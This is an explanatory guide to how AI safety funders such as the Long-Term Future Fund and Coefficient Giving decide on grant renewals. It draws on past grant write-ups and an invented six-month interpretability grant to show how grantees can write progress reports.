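# Progress reports and retrospectives in AI safety grant renewals

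## Who renews AI safety grants and what they require grantees to report

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some people in the field work for companies, universities or nonprofits. Others live on small philanthropic grants, often for a few months at a time, and when the money runs out they need a job, a new funder or a renewal. A renewal is a further grant from a funder that has already supported someone, usually to continue the same work. Before making one, the funder has to judge what the first grant produced, and grantees are commonly advised that a record of results against the original proposal is a main factor in that judgement. Whether anyone asks for such a record depends on the funder and the legal form of the grant. It also depends on where the grantee can still apply, because a fund that had made hundreds of these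 grants closed in August 2026.

### What a small grant pays for

Most small grants pay for the grantee's time. A stipend covers living costs while someone does independent research. Other grants pay for tuition, computing power for experiments on AI models, or an upskilling period, in which the grantee learns the skills for AI safety work and doesn't have to produce research.

The Long-Term Future Fund pooled donations and spent them mainly on early, small and speculative projects. From 2017 it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, or roughly $42,000 each, according to EA Funds, the grantmaking organisation that housed it. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues counted 327 payments worth $12.16 million, or about $37,000 each, in their report on the fund's grants from January 2022 to April 2023. Monthly rates vary much more than these averages suggest. In EA Funds' payout report *May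 2021* (2021), the researcher Adam Shimi received $60,000 for a year of independent alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend). An entry for 2025 in Longterm Wiki's *Grant* pages shows $45,000 for three months of independent research on AI governance, three times as much per month.

Short grants suit a funder that does not yet know the applicant. A few months of work give the funder some evidence about the person, and the loss is small if the project fails. According to EA Funds, a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot runs at all.

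Many of these grants are not meant to be renewed because they fund something that ends, such as a course. A successful upskilling grant leads to a job, a place in a research programme or a research proposal, and the proposal is a new application even if it goes to the same fund. Shimi's grant was also meant to help with a career transition. So the lack of a second grant is weak evidence that the first one failed.

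Funders of early-stage work also tend to practise hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail because a few may succeed greatly. Suppose a fund makes twenty grants of $40,000, and nineteen achieve little but the twentieth starts a research group worth $5 million to the field. The fund has spent its $800,000 well, even though 95 per cent of its grants did not succeed. EA Funds expects most grants from its newest fund to bring modest or no returns, and an occasional large success to make up for them. A funder with that outlook can forgive a failed project fairly easily, but has less reason to keep funding a middling one, since the same money would fund another attempt at a large success.

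### Reports, check-ins, applications and retrospectives

Grantees and funders use the word "report" loosely, and it can refer to any of four things with different readers and different consequences.

| Account | Who starts it | When | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report under the grant agreement | The funder, or the body that pays out the money | On dates in the agreement | Showing how the grantee spent the money, often to meet a legal duty |
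| Check-in | The fund manager or grant investigator | During the grant | Learning how the work is going, by a call or a short form |
| Renewal application | Usually the grantee | Near the end of the grant or after it | Making the case for more money |
| Retrospective | The grantee | Usually after the work ends | Reviewing results, mistakes and lessons, often in public |

A grantee can satisfy a grant agreement with a page of text and a list of expenses that don't show the fund manager whether the work was any good. A frank call halfway through the grant may tell the manager most of what matters, but it may not fulfill a legal duty to report. A retrospective is voluntary unless the agreement requires one, and its readers include other researchers and possible future funders.

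The fund, not the grantee, writes payout reports, and they mostly explain why the managers made a grant. The highlights in EA Funds' payout report *December 2021* (2021), for example, are grants that looked most exciting "ex ante", before the work had happened. One was $50,000 for the alignment researcher John Wentworth, whose work the fund had already written about. A private funder paid for it on the fund's recommendation, so even a researcher whom a fund knows well may get the next grant from a different funder.

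These documents are also an incomplete public record. The fund showed its write-ups to grantees before publishing them, and it could make anonymous grants or refer people to private donors. Of the grantees Bergal and colleagues covered, 52 asked the fund to leave them out of the public reports; their grants totaled $1.41 million. By the end of 2021 the managers had also cut most write-ups to a sentence, because they had more grants to cover in the same amount of time. Anyone looking for a model progress report in the old payout reports will find reasons for funding people and comparatively little about what they went on to do.

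### What funders require

Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has published the clearest rules. According to its *Grantmaking Process*, it requires no formal written report by default, but the law sometimes obliges it or one of its funding partners to collect a short narrative report, a financial report or both. This typically applies to grants to individuals, international organisations without US tax-exempt status and for-profit companies, and to grants that involve lobbying.

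That first exception matters more than the default for small AI safety grants, because an independent researcher on a stipend is an individual, and individuals typically have to report. The grant agreement states this requirement, and the grants team points it out by email.

The exceptions make more sense given how grants are paid. Coefficient Giving's staff investigate and recommend a grant, but the company that employs most of them generally does not pay it. An external partner, such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or the Good Ventures Foundation, does its own legal checks and formally approves the grant. A required report may therefore serve the partner's legal needs more than those of the investigator who will later consider a renewal. A grantee who wants the investigator to see the results should probably send them directly.

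The investigator normally hears about the work through check-ins. Coefficient Giving commonly holds these every six months, by phone or by form, and asks about progress, difficulties and any questions left open when it approved the grant. But it may skip them, especially for smaller grants, and a three-month stipend would end before the first six-monthly check-in. An individual on a short grant may therefore be legally required to submit a report but never have a check-in, which is nearly the opposite of what the default rules suggest.

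If a grant is eligible for renewal, Coefficient Giving opens another investigation as the end date approaches, and focuses more on progress since the last grant. Some of its funds begin with an internal stage called "Strong Interest", in which an investigator seeks early agreement from senior colleagues. These funds commonly skip that stage when the renewal is not much larger than the original grant.

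The Long-Term Future Fund's requirements are harder to establish because EA Funds does not appear to have published the grant agreement it used or any reporting form for grantees. The fund's payout reports show what it told donors, so they aren't evidence of what grantees had to report. Former grantees would need to check their own agreements, because a fund's closure does not by itself cancel a duty to report on money already paid.

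Some funders build a point of review into the original grant. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* programme awards $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year, typically in grants of $10,000 to over $300,000, and may pay for longer or more expensive projects in instalments. Later instalments are part of the original award, whereas a renewal requires a new decision.

### Where a grantee can apply since August 2026

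The Long-Term Future Fund has closed, so its grantees can no longer renew their grants. Any further funding will be a first grant from another funder, although some of the same people may evaluate it. EA Funds said the fund's identity had been closely tied to the people who ran it, and it chose to start a separate fund with a new team instead of handing over the name.

That successor, the Transformative AI Fund, makes grants to individuals, new organisations and existing organisations with new projects, typically of $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page. EA Funds has neither offered renewals nor ruled them out. An established organisation that wants another year of funding for the same programme fits the stated scope badly. Someone who has finished an upskilling grant and wants to start a research project fits it well, and an individual continuing the same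 research falls somewhere between. The fund's stated reasoning also leans against long-term support, since EA Funds describes small first grants as a way to get an organisation to the point where larger institutional funders can take over.

The fund also has limited money. It started with about $1 million, enough for roughly two dozen grants at the old fund's average size, and is trying to raise several times more. Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund, advises the new team, so it may retain some knowledge of past grantees. The team plans to track the outcomes of its grants and publish quarterly reports that include an assessment of impact. That would be hard to do without information from grantees, but the launch announcement does not specify what they will have to send. EA Funds promised to publish the first report before the end of 2026. A list of repeat grants in that report,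 or the lack of one, would be the first real evidence on renewals.

The outgoing managers of the Long-Term Future Fund kept control of up to three-quarters of its remaining balance, to spend mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, and left the rest to the Transformative AI Fund (*Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, 2026). Oliver Habryka, a former manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, launched Lightcone Commons, an online platform where several funders consider the same applications. In *Lightcone Commons* (2026), he expected the first round to give away $15 million to $25 million, including about $2 million each from the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, together around a fifth of the total. Lightcone Commons has since decided that round's grants and aims to hold a new round every three months.

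Renewal is a looser concept on this platform than at an ordinary fund because funders can leave between rounds. Evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them, and funders either make their own rankings or choose which evaluators to follow. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. If one has $4 million to give, the other has $1 million, and both want to give a project its first $100,000, they pay $80,000 and $20,000. If the larger funder leaves before the next round, the project loses its main backer, however well the work went, and the grantee has to persuade people who had no part in the first decision.

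Everyone who applies through Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* page must complete the same four sections, which cover the work, the use of the money, the people involved and the logistics. The page has no separate route for renewals and doesn't mention any duty to report afterwards, though the contract for a particular grant may contain one. Applicants can edit their applications after submitting them, so they can add late results. From the second round on, evaluators will also be able to see earlier comments on organisations that have applied before, if the evaluators who wrote them made them widely visible, though the applicants themselves may never have read them.

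Some of the old managers also planned to continue part-time at the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, a nonprofit launched in December 2023 that supports technical research, policy work and training for new researchers. The fund's *Reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI* page lists grants its team had made earlier at the Long-Term Future Fund, so a former grantee may well find someone there who remembers the original proposal.

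Habryka describes copying recent live applications from the Long-Term Future Fund into Lightcone Commons, with permission, but does not mention copying reports on finished grants. It is therefore safer for a grantee whose project ended in 2025 to assume that the new evaluators have never seen an account of it, and to include the original aims and the results in the application.

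## How funders decide whether to renew a grant

In December 2020, the Long-Term Future Fund invited questions online, and Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher who was then one of its managers, explained how it decided on renewals. He wrote that the fund was happy to renew a grant as long as the applicant had been making strong progress and the managers still believed that independent work was the best option for that person. The bar tended to be higher for renewals than for first grants, he added. The fund was willing to support projects that were unlikely to succeed, but not to renew a grant for one that clearly wasn't working.

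Gleave did not mention the original proposal, so on his account a grantee could drop the plan halfway, do something better and still qualify. Excellent work might even weaken the case for a renewal, because it makes the grantee easier to employ. Gleave saw making grantees easier to employ as one purpose of the grants, because employers are wary of unproven people and funded work gives such people a portfolio.

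The managers disagreed about how long anyone should stay independent. Gleave thought it was hard to do great research alone and wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant. Others worried more about bad incentives at established institutions, especially universities. When a commenter objected that AI safety organisations had too few openings, Asya Bergal, another manager, agreed and said this was one reason she was excited to fund independent work. Gleave accepted that competition was fierce but preferred to help organisations grow faster. A renewal could therefore depend partly on which manager handled it.

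### Why the bar looks higher the second time

A principal investigator, one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, studied each application and turned these judgements into a score from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold. The fund told donors in 2023 that this threshold had historically been between 2.0 and 2.5, but that a shortage of money had pushed it up to 2.9. It described no separate threshold for renewals.

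An invented example shows why. Suppose 100 people apply for a first grant, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being a strong researcher. In arbitrary units unrelated to the fund's scores, a grant to a strong researcher produces work worth 10, a grant to anyone else produces work worth 1, and the bar for funding is 2.5. The expected value of each grant is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8, so the fund supports all 100. Strong researchers then have a 70 per cent chance of getting good results, and the others have a 20 per cent chance.

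| Group | Strong | Not strong | Chance of being strong | Expected value of a grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 applicants | 20 | 80 | 20% | 2.8 |
| The 30 with good results | 14 | 16 | 47% | 5.2 |
| The 70 with poor results | 6 | 64 | 9% | 1.8 |

The fund keeps its bar at 2.5, renews 30 grants and ends 70. It seems to grantees to have become much stricter, but it has only learned more about them. It also mistakenly turns away six strong researchers and keeps sixteen who are not strong.

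A first grant also helps the fund learn whom to support next, which a renewal mostly does not. If an applicant has only a 15 per cent chance of being strong, the expected value of the work is 2.35, which is below the bar. But there is a 27.5 per cent chance of good results, after which a second grant of the same size would be worth about 4.4, or 1.9 more than the fund could get elsewhere. That possibility adds about 0.5 to the value of the first grant and lifts it over the bar. By the time of a renewal the fund already has much of this information, so the work itself has to justify more of the cost. The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund's *Our grantmaking process* also lists "information value" among its criteria. The ARM Fund's team first paid for Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety partly to find out whether that kind of outreach could work.

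The actual bar for funding also moved for reasons unrelated to any grantee. The Long-Term Future Fund raised it at the end of 2022, when less money was available for the field. In the report *April 2023*, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28 per cent of the grants made earlier in 2022. The fund accepted 37.4 per cent of all applications between January 2022 and April 2023. Over the next eleven months it accepted 159 of 825, or 19.3 per cent, according to the report *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024). Neither report gives a separate rate for renewals, but someone who won a grant in early 2022 and reapplied in 2023 could have been rejected with work of the same quality.

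Weak results from an earlier grant didn't always rule out another. To show donors what extra money would buy, the Long-Term Future Fund combined real applications into fictional ones. One was an $85,000 request from a computer science PhD whom the fund had already paid to learn machine learning safety, "without substantial results", and who now wanted to move into a more theoretical area. The fund would probably have supported this person only if it had raised enough to return to its old funding bar of 2.0.

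### How Coefficient Giving uses check-ins

Coefficient Giving collects much of its evidence while a grant is still running, through check-ins roughly every six months. According to Davis's *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins* (2018), written when the funder was called Open Philanthropy, what staff learn in these check-ins about execution and results is central to deciding whether, and to what extent, to renew a grant.

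Investigators sorted what they learned into "updates, lessons, and impact". An update is any development that makes the investigator expect more or less impact from the grant than they did at the start. A lesson is rarer and changes the investigator's view of how to give money well. Staff used "impact" only for major milestones, where the grant had made the world better or worse. A new paper or a successful hire is only an update, so a long list of publications would not by itself have shown impact. Meeting the grant's objectives generally counted as a positive update because the investigator had usually been unsure that the grantee would meet them.

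Davis also argued against requiring grantees to account for their grants in detail. Many philanthropists require thorough reports to confirm that grantees spent the money exactly as intended. Open Philanthropy had once assumed it would do much the same, but it found limited value in such reports. Long shots usually fail even when nobody makes a mistake, and people in advocacy or science often do roughly what they promised without achieving the result they wanted.

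The argument depends on how much a funder can learn from one result. In the invented example it can learn a lot, because strong researchers are much more likely than others to get good results. If instead they succeeded 25 per cent of the time and everyone else 20 per cent, the expected value of another grant would be about 3.1 after good results and 2.7 after poor ones. Both are above the bar of 2.5, so the fund would renew either way and would gain nothing by tracking results closely. Davis thought that many policy and field-building grants were like this, and named three organisations whose grants the funder had renewed without any major update. The case against close tracking is less convincing for a six-month research stipend, because a fund manager can read what a researcher has written and judge how good it is, whereas a policy campaign can be well run and still lose.

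Protect the People ran a programme to help Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States. In 2016 it placed 58 people against a goal of 150, and the funder did not renew the grant. Davis attributed the decision largely to what staff had learned from the shortfall, rather than to the missed goal itself. American farmers were less interested in hiring Haitians than expected, and the visa process had too many bureaucratic problems to sustain a large flow of workers. Another year of funding would have met the same obstacles. After the grant ended, two of the participating farms secured 59 visas for Haitian farmers, so the first count may have understated what the programme achieved.

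At renewal, Davis's investigators revisited the questions they had raised before the first grant, scored their own predictions and considered whether the strategy needed to change. This resembles the common advice to compare results with the proposal, but the comparison is with the funder's own forecast, which the grantee may never have seen. For example, an investigator who gave a paper a 30 per cent chance of appearing within a year will be pleased if it does, even if the applicant had promised two papers.

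When Coefficient Giving investigates a renewal, it now also considers the case for another round of funding. Some renewal investigations are faster and simpler than the original. A first investigation typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time, so a grantee who seeks renewal four weeks before their money runs out has probably started too late.

### Whether more money would work as well

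Whether to renew a grant is a separate question from whether the last round went well. The ARM Fund counts past success in an applicant's favour, but it also considers what the additional money would do. It gives the example of a researcher who does good work with $100,000 but might not be able to use millions productively. The same problem can arise with much smaller sums. Six good months of working alone are decent evidence that another six would go well, but little evidence that the researcher could manage two assistants.

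A fund sometimes stops supporting a grantee because the grantee has succeeded. The Long-Term Future Fund made a second grant, of $20,000, to Roam Research, the company behind a note-taking tool that many researchers had adopted. Habryka (2019) praised the product and reported many positive testimonials, but said the fund did not plan to recommend any more grants to the company. Roam was well placed to raise money elsewhere, so another grant from a small fund would have made less difference.

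### The reasons managers gave

Payout reports allow a partial test of these accounts, because managers sometimes explained why they had funded someone again. They published no explanations for refusing renewals, so the cases can't show how often departing from the proposal counted against a grantee.

Robert Miles has the longest record. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) payout report lists his first grant, $39,000 for videos on AI alignment. In the fund's *September 2020* (2020) report, Habryka described the next grant, for $60,000, as mostly a renewal. The main reason was Miles's output. Average views had risen about fivefold, to more than 100,000 per video, and Habryka thought it possible that over 15 per cent of the people who had discovered AI alignment in the previous year had done so through the channel. He also trusted Miles to act carefully if rapid growth turned out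 to be bad for the field.

By the 2023–24 round, Miles's video output had slowed. The fund gave him $121,575, including a $71,000 stipend, although Zhang, Parikh and colleagues counted it against the application that he had made no new videos in the last year. He had since released a long one, which partly explained the gap. They also thought his other projects were less valuable than the videos, though the principal investigator rated even those well above the fund's marginal grants. The fund decided in his favor because he had made popular, accurate videos for several years at a stipend far below what he could have earned elsewhere. He would have looked like a poor candidate if the fund had strictly compared his past year with a production schedule.

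Joe Collman had much less to show. His first grant, of $10,000, was for learning about AI safety and exploring "debate", a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue opposing sides for a human judge. Habryka recommended it mostly on referrals and testimonials. Ten months later Collman received $25,000 to continue. In the Long-Term Future Fund's write-up, Gleave cited positive feedback on the work and a new collaboration with Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, but no finished paper. Collman had originally proposed a solo project with guidance from another researcher, so the collaboration went beyond his plan. Gleave was usually doubtful about independent research, but Collman had shown that he could make progress alone and work with established people. Gleave therefore justified the renewal more by early progress, as other researchers judged it, than by output or a match with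 the proposal.

The fund managers asked John Wentworth for less of a plan as his record grew. In 2019 he received $30,000 to build a theory of abstraction. Habryka based that grant on testimonials and on leading researchers' responses to Wentworth's online posts. The next write-up, in EA Funds' May 2021 report, covers $35,000 to test whether AI models tend to learn the same natural concepts that people use. Four of the six managers gave that application the maximum score. Evan Hubinger, who wrote it up, liked the project but would have supported Wentworth anyway. He wanted researchers who had proved themselves to have "a sort of tenure", so that they could follow ideas others doubted. Later that year Wentworth asked for $50,000 for six months of general research. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues record in *Long-Term Future Fund* that Hubinger thought someone so experienced could be trusted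 with open-ended work.

Managers could fund work they doubted. Habryka disagreed strongly with the direction of Alexander Turner's alignment research, yet in 2023 the fund approved $220,000 for Turner after a series of smaller grants. Bergal and colleagues report that Habryka thought Turner had done high-quality work and had found more of interest in that direction than Habryka had expected. He considered it especially important to reward research that proved him partly wrong. Habryka went further with David Manheim, a policy researcher, and encouraged him to work on whatever Manheim thought best. When Manheim applied again, Habryka supported an $80,000 grant partly because nothing had changed his good opinion of Manheim, according to EA Funds.

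Tegan McCaslin's AI forecasting research is a clearer example of a grant renewed because of earlier output. EA Funds' May 2021 report describes her third grant, for $80,401. The manager Daniel Eth supported it mainly because of what the first two had produced: a report comparing the brains of primates and birds, and a draft comparing biological evolution with machine learning. Eth read one and skimmed the other. He thought both had too few data points, and he wasn't sure that independent work was the best arrangement for her, but he wanted more research of the same kind.

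In other cases new results played almost no part. The organisers of a Cambridge summer camp received $32,660 although the pandemic had prevented them from holding a camp since their last grant. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) report, Habryka relied on his earlier assessment and some new positive references. Daniel Filan applied for $23,544 to make twelve more episodes of a podcast on AI risk and included a survey of how people rated it. Bergal and colleagues report that Bergal did not look at the survey closely because she already leaned strongly towards funding him.

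A progress report could matter more when a funder was unsure. Josh Jacobson asked for $106,000 to study practical ways of improving the productivity and safety of people working on long-term risks. The committee handling the request, which included a representative of EA Funds, did not know whether the project would succeed. According to EA Funds, the committee offered $53,000 at once and another $53,000 after six months if the progress report was satisfactory. The second payment was an instalment, not a renewal, but this is the only case here in which the funder made further money depend on a report.

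The managers disagreed about Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that maintains websites and other shared resources for people entering AI safety. It asked for $99,330 to continue and expand this work, including pay for a full-time volunteer. The write-up by Zhang and colleagues mentions no earlier grant from the fund, so this may not strictly have been a renewal, but the managers still had to decide whether past work justified more money. The principal investigator strongly supported the application. Two others who examined it closely were not convinced that it met the bar, and some managers worried that the group was working on too many projects, about fifteen, and that weak ones would give newcomers a poor impression of the field.

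Habryka was not especially enthusiastic about any single project. He supported the grant mainly because of the leaders' past work and because many people had told him that the group had helped them in small ways that were hard to measure. Again, nobody appears to have checked results against a plan. The managers voted to approve the grant.

The fund generally leaned towards making a grant when one manager was very excited and the others were fairly neutral, on the theory that one person's strong enthusiasm is better than mild agreement at finding the rare great success. Averaging the scores can have the same effect. For example, if the threshold is 2.5, an application scored 5, 2 and 2 passes with an average of 3.0, while one that all three managers quite like and score at 2.4 does not.

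## How to write a report that supports a renewal

None of the AI safety funders discussed so far appears to have published a model renewal report. The closest equivalent is in Coefficient Giving's guide for animal charities, *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*. To renew a grant, a charity sends a budget, a list of its top accomplishments with evidence of progress towards the grant's goals, and new goals and the results that would show progress towards them. An investigator then arranges a meeting and asks follow-up questions.

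Legally required reports play no part in the animal welfare team's renewal decisions. Staff typically don't see the reports that the Silicon Valley Community Foundation collects, according to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*. Grantees should still file them, because the IRS, the US tax authority, requires advance approval for some grants to individuals, and a renewal is exempt only if, among other conditions, the grantee has provided the reports due on the first grant.

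Two funders' closing forms suggest what else to include. Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to fund, asks for results "including major changes from the original proposal" and a breakdown of spending. Public Welfare Foundation's *PWF Final Report Template* (2014), from outside AI safety, has grantees refer to their proposal and list any activities they had not anticipated or decided not to undertake. It limits the report to five pages.

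Even five pages may be too many. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which uses the same allocation method as Lightcone Commons, expects its evaluators to spend about 30 hours on a round. One evaluator recalls in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the 2026 round had more than 200 applications, which leaves about nine minutes for each. This evaluator spent more than 30 hours and still felt short of time. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* gives applicants only 250 words for the whole proposal, so the results of an earlier grant have to fit into two or three sentences. A sensible format is therefore one page that can be understood on its own, with links to everything else.

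A full report has nine parts, though no single funder asks for all of them.

| Part | Question it answers | Who asks |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, amount and dates | What did the first funder pay for? | Nobody directly, but a new evaluator won't have seen the proposal |
| Each proposed output, with evidence | What did the money produce? | Coefficient Giving's animal welfare team |
| Changes of plan | Why do the results differ from the proposal? | Manifund, Public Welfare Foundation |
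| Negative results | Did the idea fail, or the execution? | Coefficient Giving asks about difficulties at check-ins; the distinction is an inference |
| Unplanned results | What else came of the grant? | Public Welfare Foundation |
| Money spent and unspent | Where did it go, and what is left? | Manifund |
| Counterfactual | Would the work have happened anyway? | Coefficient Giving's career programme, about the grant sought |
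| Lessons | What does the grantee now think about the doubts raised at the start? | Coefficient Giving, at check-ins |
| Next request and milestones | What would more money do? | Coefficient Giving, Lightcone Commons |

### An invented six-month grant

Suppose a researcher receives $36,000 to work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, from 1 January to 30 June 2027. The grant and all its details are invented. The plan is to build a probe, a small program that reads a language model's internal activity and predicts whether the statement being processed is true. The researcher proposes three outputs, and by the end of June the core of the report looks like this:

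| Proposed | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Public dataset of 2,000 true and false statements, with code, by March | Delivered on 20 February; two other groups now use it | Links to the dataset and to both groups' code |
| Test of the probe on a model with 70 billion parameters, by May | Dropped on 4 March, after the probe failed a check on a small model | Link to the results of the check |
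| Workshop paper on using the probe to catch false answers, by June | Replaced by a paper on why the probe failed, with a test for other probes; submitted on 12 June | Link to the paper |

The first column should repeat the proposal word for word, because a paraphrase written in June tends to drift towards what happened. The grantee should also check the grant's one-line public description, since a new evaluator who looks up an old grant may find nothing else. Zhang and colleagues explain that these lines in the Long-Term Future Fund's lists usually came from grantees' own applications, though managers occasionally adjusted them when the scope changed.

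The dropped test is the hardest entry to write. A weak version might read:

> Scaling experiments: partly complete. We made good progress here but chose to prioritise other promising directions.

A strong version of the same entry is longer, but a fund manager can act on it:

> On 4 March I dropped the test on a 70-billion-parameter model. On the small model, the probe correctly classified 91 per cent of the original statements but only 54 per cent of the same statements with "not" added, and guessing would score 50 per cent. It had picked up the wording, so a larger test would have measured the wrong thing. I told the fund manager on 6 March. Of the $4,000 set aside for this test, $3,800 is left.

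A reader of the weak entry can't tell whether the researcher made a sound decision or lost interest. The strong entry gives the reader a number to check and shows that the researcher stopped before spending most of the money.

### Changes of plan

Grantees should tell their funder about a large change before the final report. Coefficient Giving wants institutions to tell their programme officer about significant changes in their activities, and it sometimes has to amend the grant documents. It has separate guidance for individuals, but any grantee can email the funder on the day of the decision, which takes little time and leaves a dated record.

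A proposal can leave room for later changes of direction. A software engineer with an upskilling grant from the Long-Term Future Fund published a retrospective after five months. The engineer had planned to go deeper into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, but decided that transformers, the design behind today's language models, mattered more. The plan had reserved a good deal of time for a subfield to be chosen later, so the retrospective could present the switch as a choice that the funder had in effect approved. The new skills helped the engineer win a place in a research programme.

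Bryce Cai made a larger change. Coefficient Giving paid for three to six months of his move into AI safety research, and he planned to spend that time on introductory projects. Then SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, offered him an internship. He took it, built tests of how well AI agents can design proteins with existing biology software, and got a full-time job there. He can explain the change in one sentence by saying that a better route to the same goal appeared. However, Coefficient Giving chose this story to advertise the programme, so applicants can learn little from it about how the funder treats unsuccessful changes.

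Sometimes a project keeps almost nothing of its original idea. Neuronpedia began as a game and received its first funding, $2,500, in July 2023. Its developers turned it into software for interpretability research, which Google DeepMind and Anthropic use, according to *Regranting in 2026*. It later received funding from four more sources, including the Long-Term Future Fund. A report on a change like this should start with who uses the new product, and it needs only a brief explanation of why the old one was dropped.

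### Negative results and missing outputs

A negative result can be what the funder paid for. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Joshua Clymer $1,500 to rent computing power for his first technical AI safety project, which tested whether models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks would also follow them on hard ones. The paper found that reward models, which score other models' answers during training, did not reliably learn to judge whether an answer followed the instructions, and tended to favour personas that resembled text from the internet. Zhang and colleagues included the grant among their highlights and reported the finding without apology. The experiment was cheap and clearly answered a question the fund cared about.

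Failed execution needs a different kind of entry, because it gives the funder information about the grantee. The organiser of an alignment research programme of up to five weeks reported that 298 people had signed up but only about 15 had taken part. The programme had started two weeks late. The organiser had promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants, then found that nobody else on the team could write it. Custom reviewing software took days to fix and was slower than working by hand. Next time, the organiser planned to give feedback to only the first 50 applicants and to allow at least three months for preparation. These commitments are more useful than a vague promise to communicate better, because a funder can check whether the next plan and budget reflect them.

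A missing output may also mean that the work needs more time. The leader of a small research fellowship, supported by a $60,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, had no papers after three months because there were no substantial results yet. The four fellows had needed most of that time to learn the field, and the leader argued that mathematical research of this kind is slower than training a small model and measuring what it does. The leader also conceded in the retrospective that their own skill was part of the problem, since other people had produced comparable results in three months, and this admission makes the rest of the account easier to believe. But the leader had seen the same slow start in an earlier project, so a fund manager could reasonably ask what the next few months would produce that the first three had not. The leader's answer was that the same fellows would continue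 and were already trained.

### Unplanned results, money and the counterfactual

Unplanned results belong in the report if they bear on the grant's purpose. Cadenza Labs, a group of four interpretability researchers, asked for money on Manifund after its grant from the Long-Term Future Fund ended in September 2023. It listed its research and software, but also a YouTube channel, a linear algebra retreat, invitations to other retreats and talks at a summer school. Some of these may have been valuable, but without knowing what came of them, an evaluator with nine minutes has to guess which ones matter.

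Gabriel Mukobi's progress report is a better model, at least as Zhang and colleagues summarise it. The Long-Term Future Fund had given him $40,680 towards a master's degree at Stanford. Some managers doubted his proposed research directions and were unsure about the value of funding master's degrees. He reported several publications, which had received favourable press coverage, and offers from four of the six PhD programmes he had applied to. Those results are relevant to both doubts. He also explained that he had been able to study and do research instead of taking part-time jobs, and that he would graduate in March instead of June and not need the whole grant.

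Telling a funder about unspent money is good evidence of honesty, and it may also be compulsory. Coefficient Giving requires institutions with restricted grants to return any money they have neither spent nor committed by the end date, or to request an extension at least a month before then. For individuals on career grants, its *Educational Scholarship Guidelines*, published under its old name, Open Philanthropy, give the example of someone with $30,000 for six months of full-time study who takes a half-time job for the last two months. That person either continues for a seventh month or returns $5,000, one month's share.

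Under the same guidelines, if another funder's grant for the same purpose starts before the first one ends, the grantee normally has to return the overlapping share, unless the second funder confirms that it meant to add to the first. The engineer with the upskilling grant disclosed a similar overlap in the retrospective. The research programme paid its own stipend, so the engineer counted six to eight weeks of work as still owed to the Long-Term Future Fund.

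The accounts in the invented report take two lines. The researcher spent $30,000 on living costs and $2,200 of the $6,000 budgeted for computing, leaving $3,800. The researcher has known since March that most of this money would be left over, so has no excuse for waiting until the last week to raise it.

The report needs only a sentence or two on what would have happened without the grant, and the claim should preferably be modest. Cai estimated that his move into AI safety would have taken several months longer without his grant. Cecil Abungu, whom Coefficient Giving funded twice, thought he would probably have had to do other work to pay for his PhD. Both claims are believable because neither man said his career depended entirely on the grant. Evidence of past behaviour can support the claim. The invented researcher could write that they managed about 60 hours on the project in the six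 months before the grant, while working a full-time job.

For a renewal, the funder also needs to know what would happen without the *next* grant. Coefficient Giving's career programme may turn down promising people who have found equivalent support elsewhere, so the report should list other applications and any money already promised. Cadenza did this well, disclosing that it had reapplied to the Long-Term Future Fund and didn't know when it would hear back, and that European Union funding would probably take about a year.

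### Lessons and the next request

A lesson is worth including if it changes the next plan. Cadenza acknowledged that engineering and experiments took longer than planned, and that apart from two early blog posts it had mostly produced drafts. Yet it next planned to finish technical improvements by mid-December and a preprint by the end of the year, while working on several other pieces of writing. A sceptical reader would have wanted fewer outputs or later deadlines.

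The budget was the stronger part of the appeal. The minimum would pay four people for three months, and the full amount would pay five people for six months and cover an office and computing. Coefficient Giving likewise asks applicants how they would use grants of different sizes, and its animal welfare team accepts a lower and a higher budget as long as one of them is no larger than the current grant.

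Cadenza also included a premortem, a list of the most likely reasons for failure. Much of it covered the risk that interpretability itself would prove hopeless, which an evaluator could have identified without meeting the group. The group's admission that it had received little feedback on its research agenda was more useful, because a funder could help with that.

Cadenza later filed a closing report with Manifund. It had raised only a small part of what it wanted, enough to cover two people's costs during a stay in Berkeley, some computing and a conference. A workshop had accepted its paper on a way to improve probes, and a larger conference was reviewing it. That was a fair result for partial funding, but the group did not go back through the outputs in its appeal, so a donor could not tell what had become of the two unfinished drafts. The group could have reported on both in two rows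 of a table like the invented one.

The invented researcher asks for $32,000 for six months, or $16,000 for three. By 30 September they will run their new test on five probes that other groups have published. If all five pass, the fault was probably specific to their own probe, and they will stop and return the remaining money. No funder here asks for a stopping rule, but including one addresses Gleave's worry about renewing projects that clearly aren't working.

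### When to start

A typical Coefficient Giving investigation takes one to three months, and conditional approval often takes another one to two weeks. In 2024 the median time to pay an individual was 22 days. Together these steps take roughly two to four months. The total could be a few weeks longer, because half of individual grantees waited more than 22 days and Coefficient Giving is inconsistent about whether the 22 days run from conditional or formal approval. Its career programme decides faster, and aims to review proposals within six weeks.

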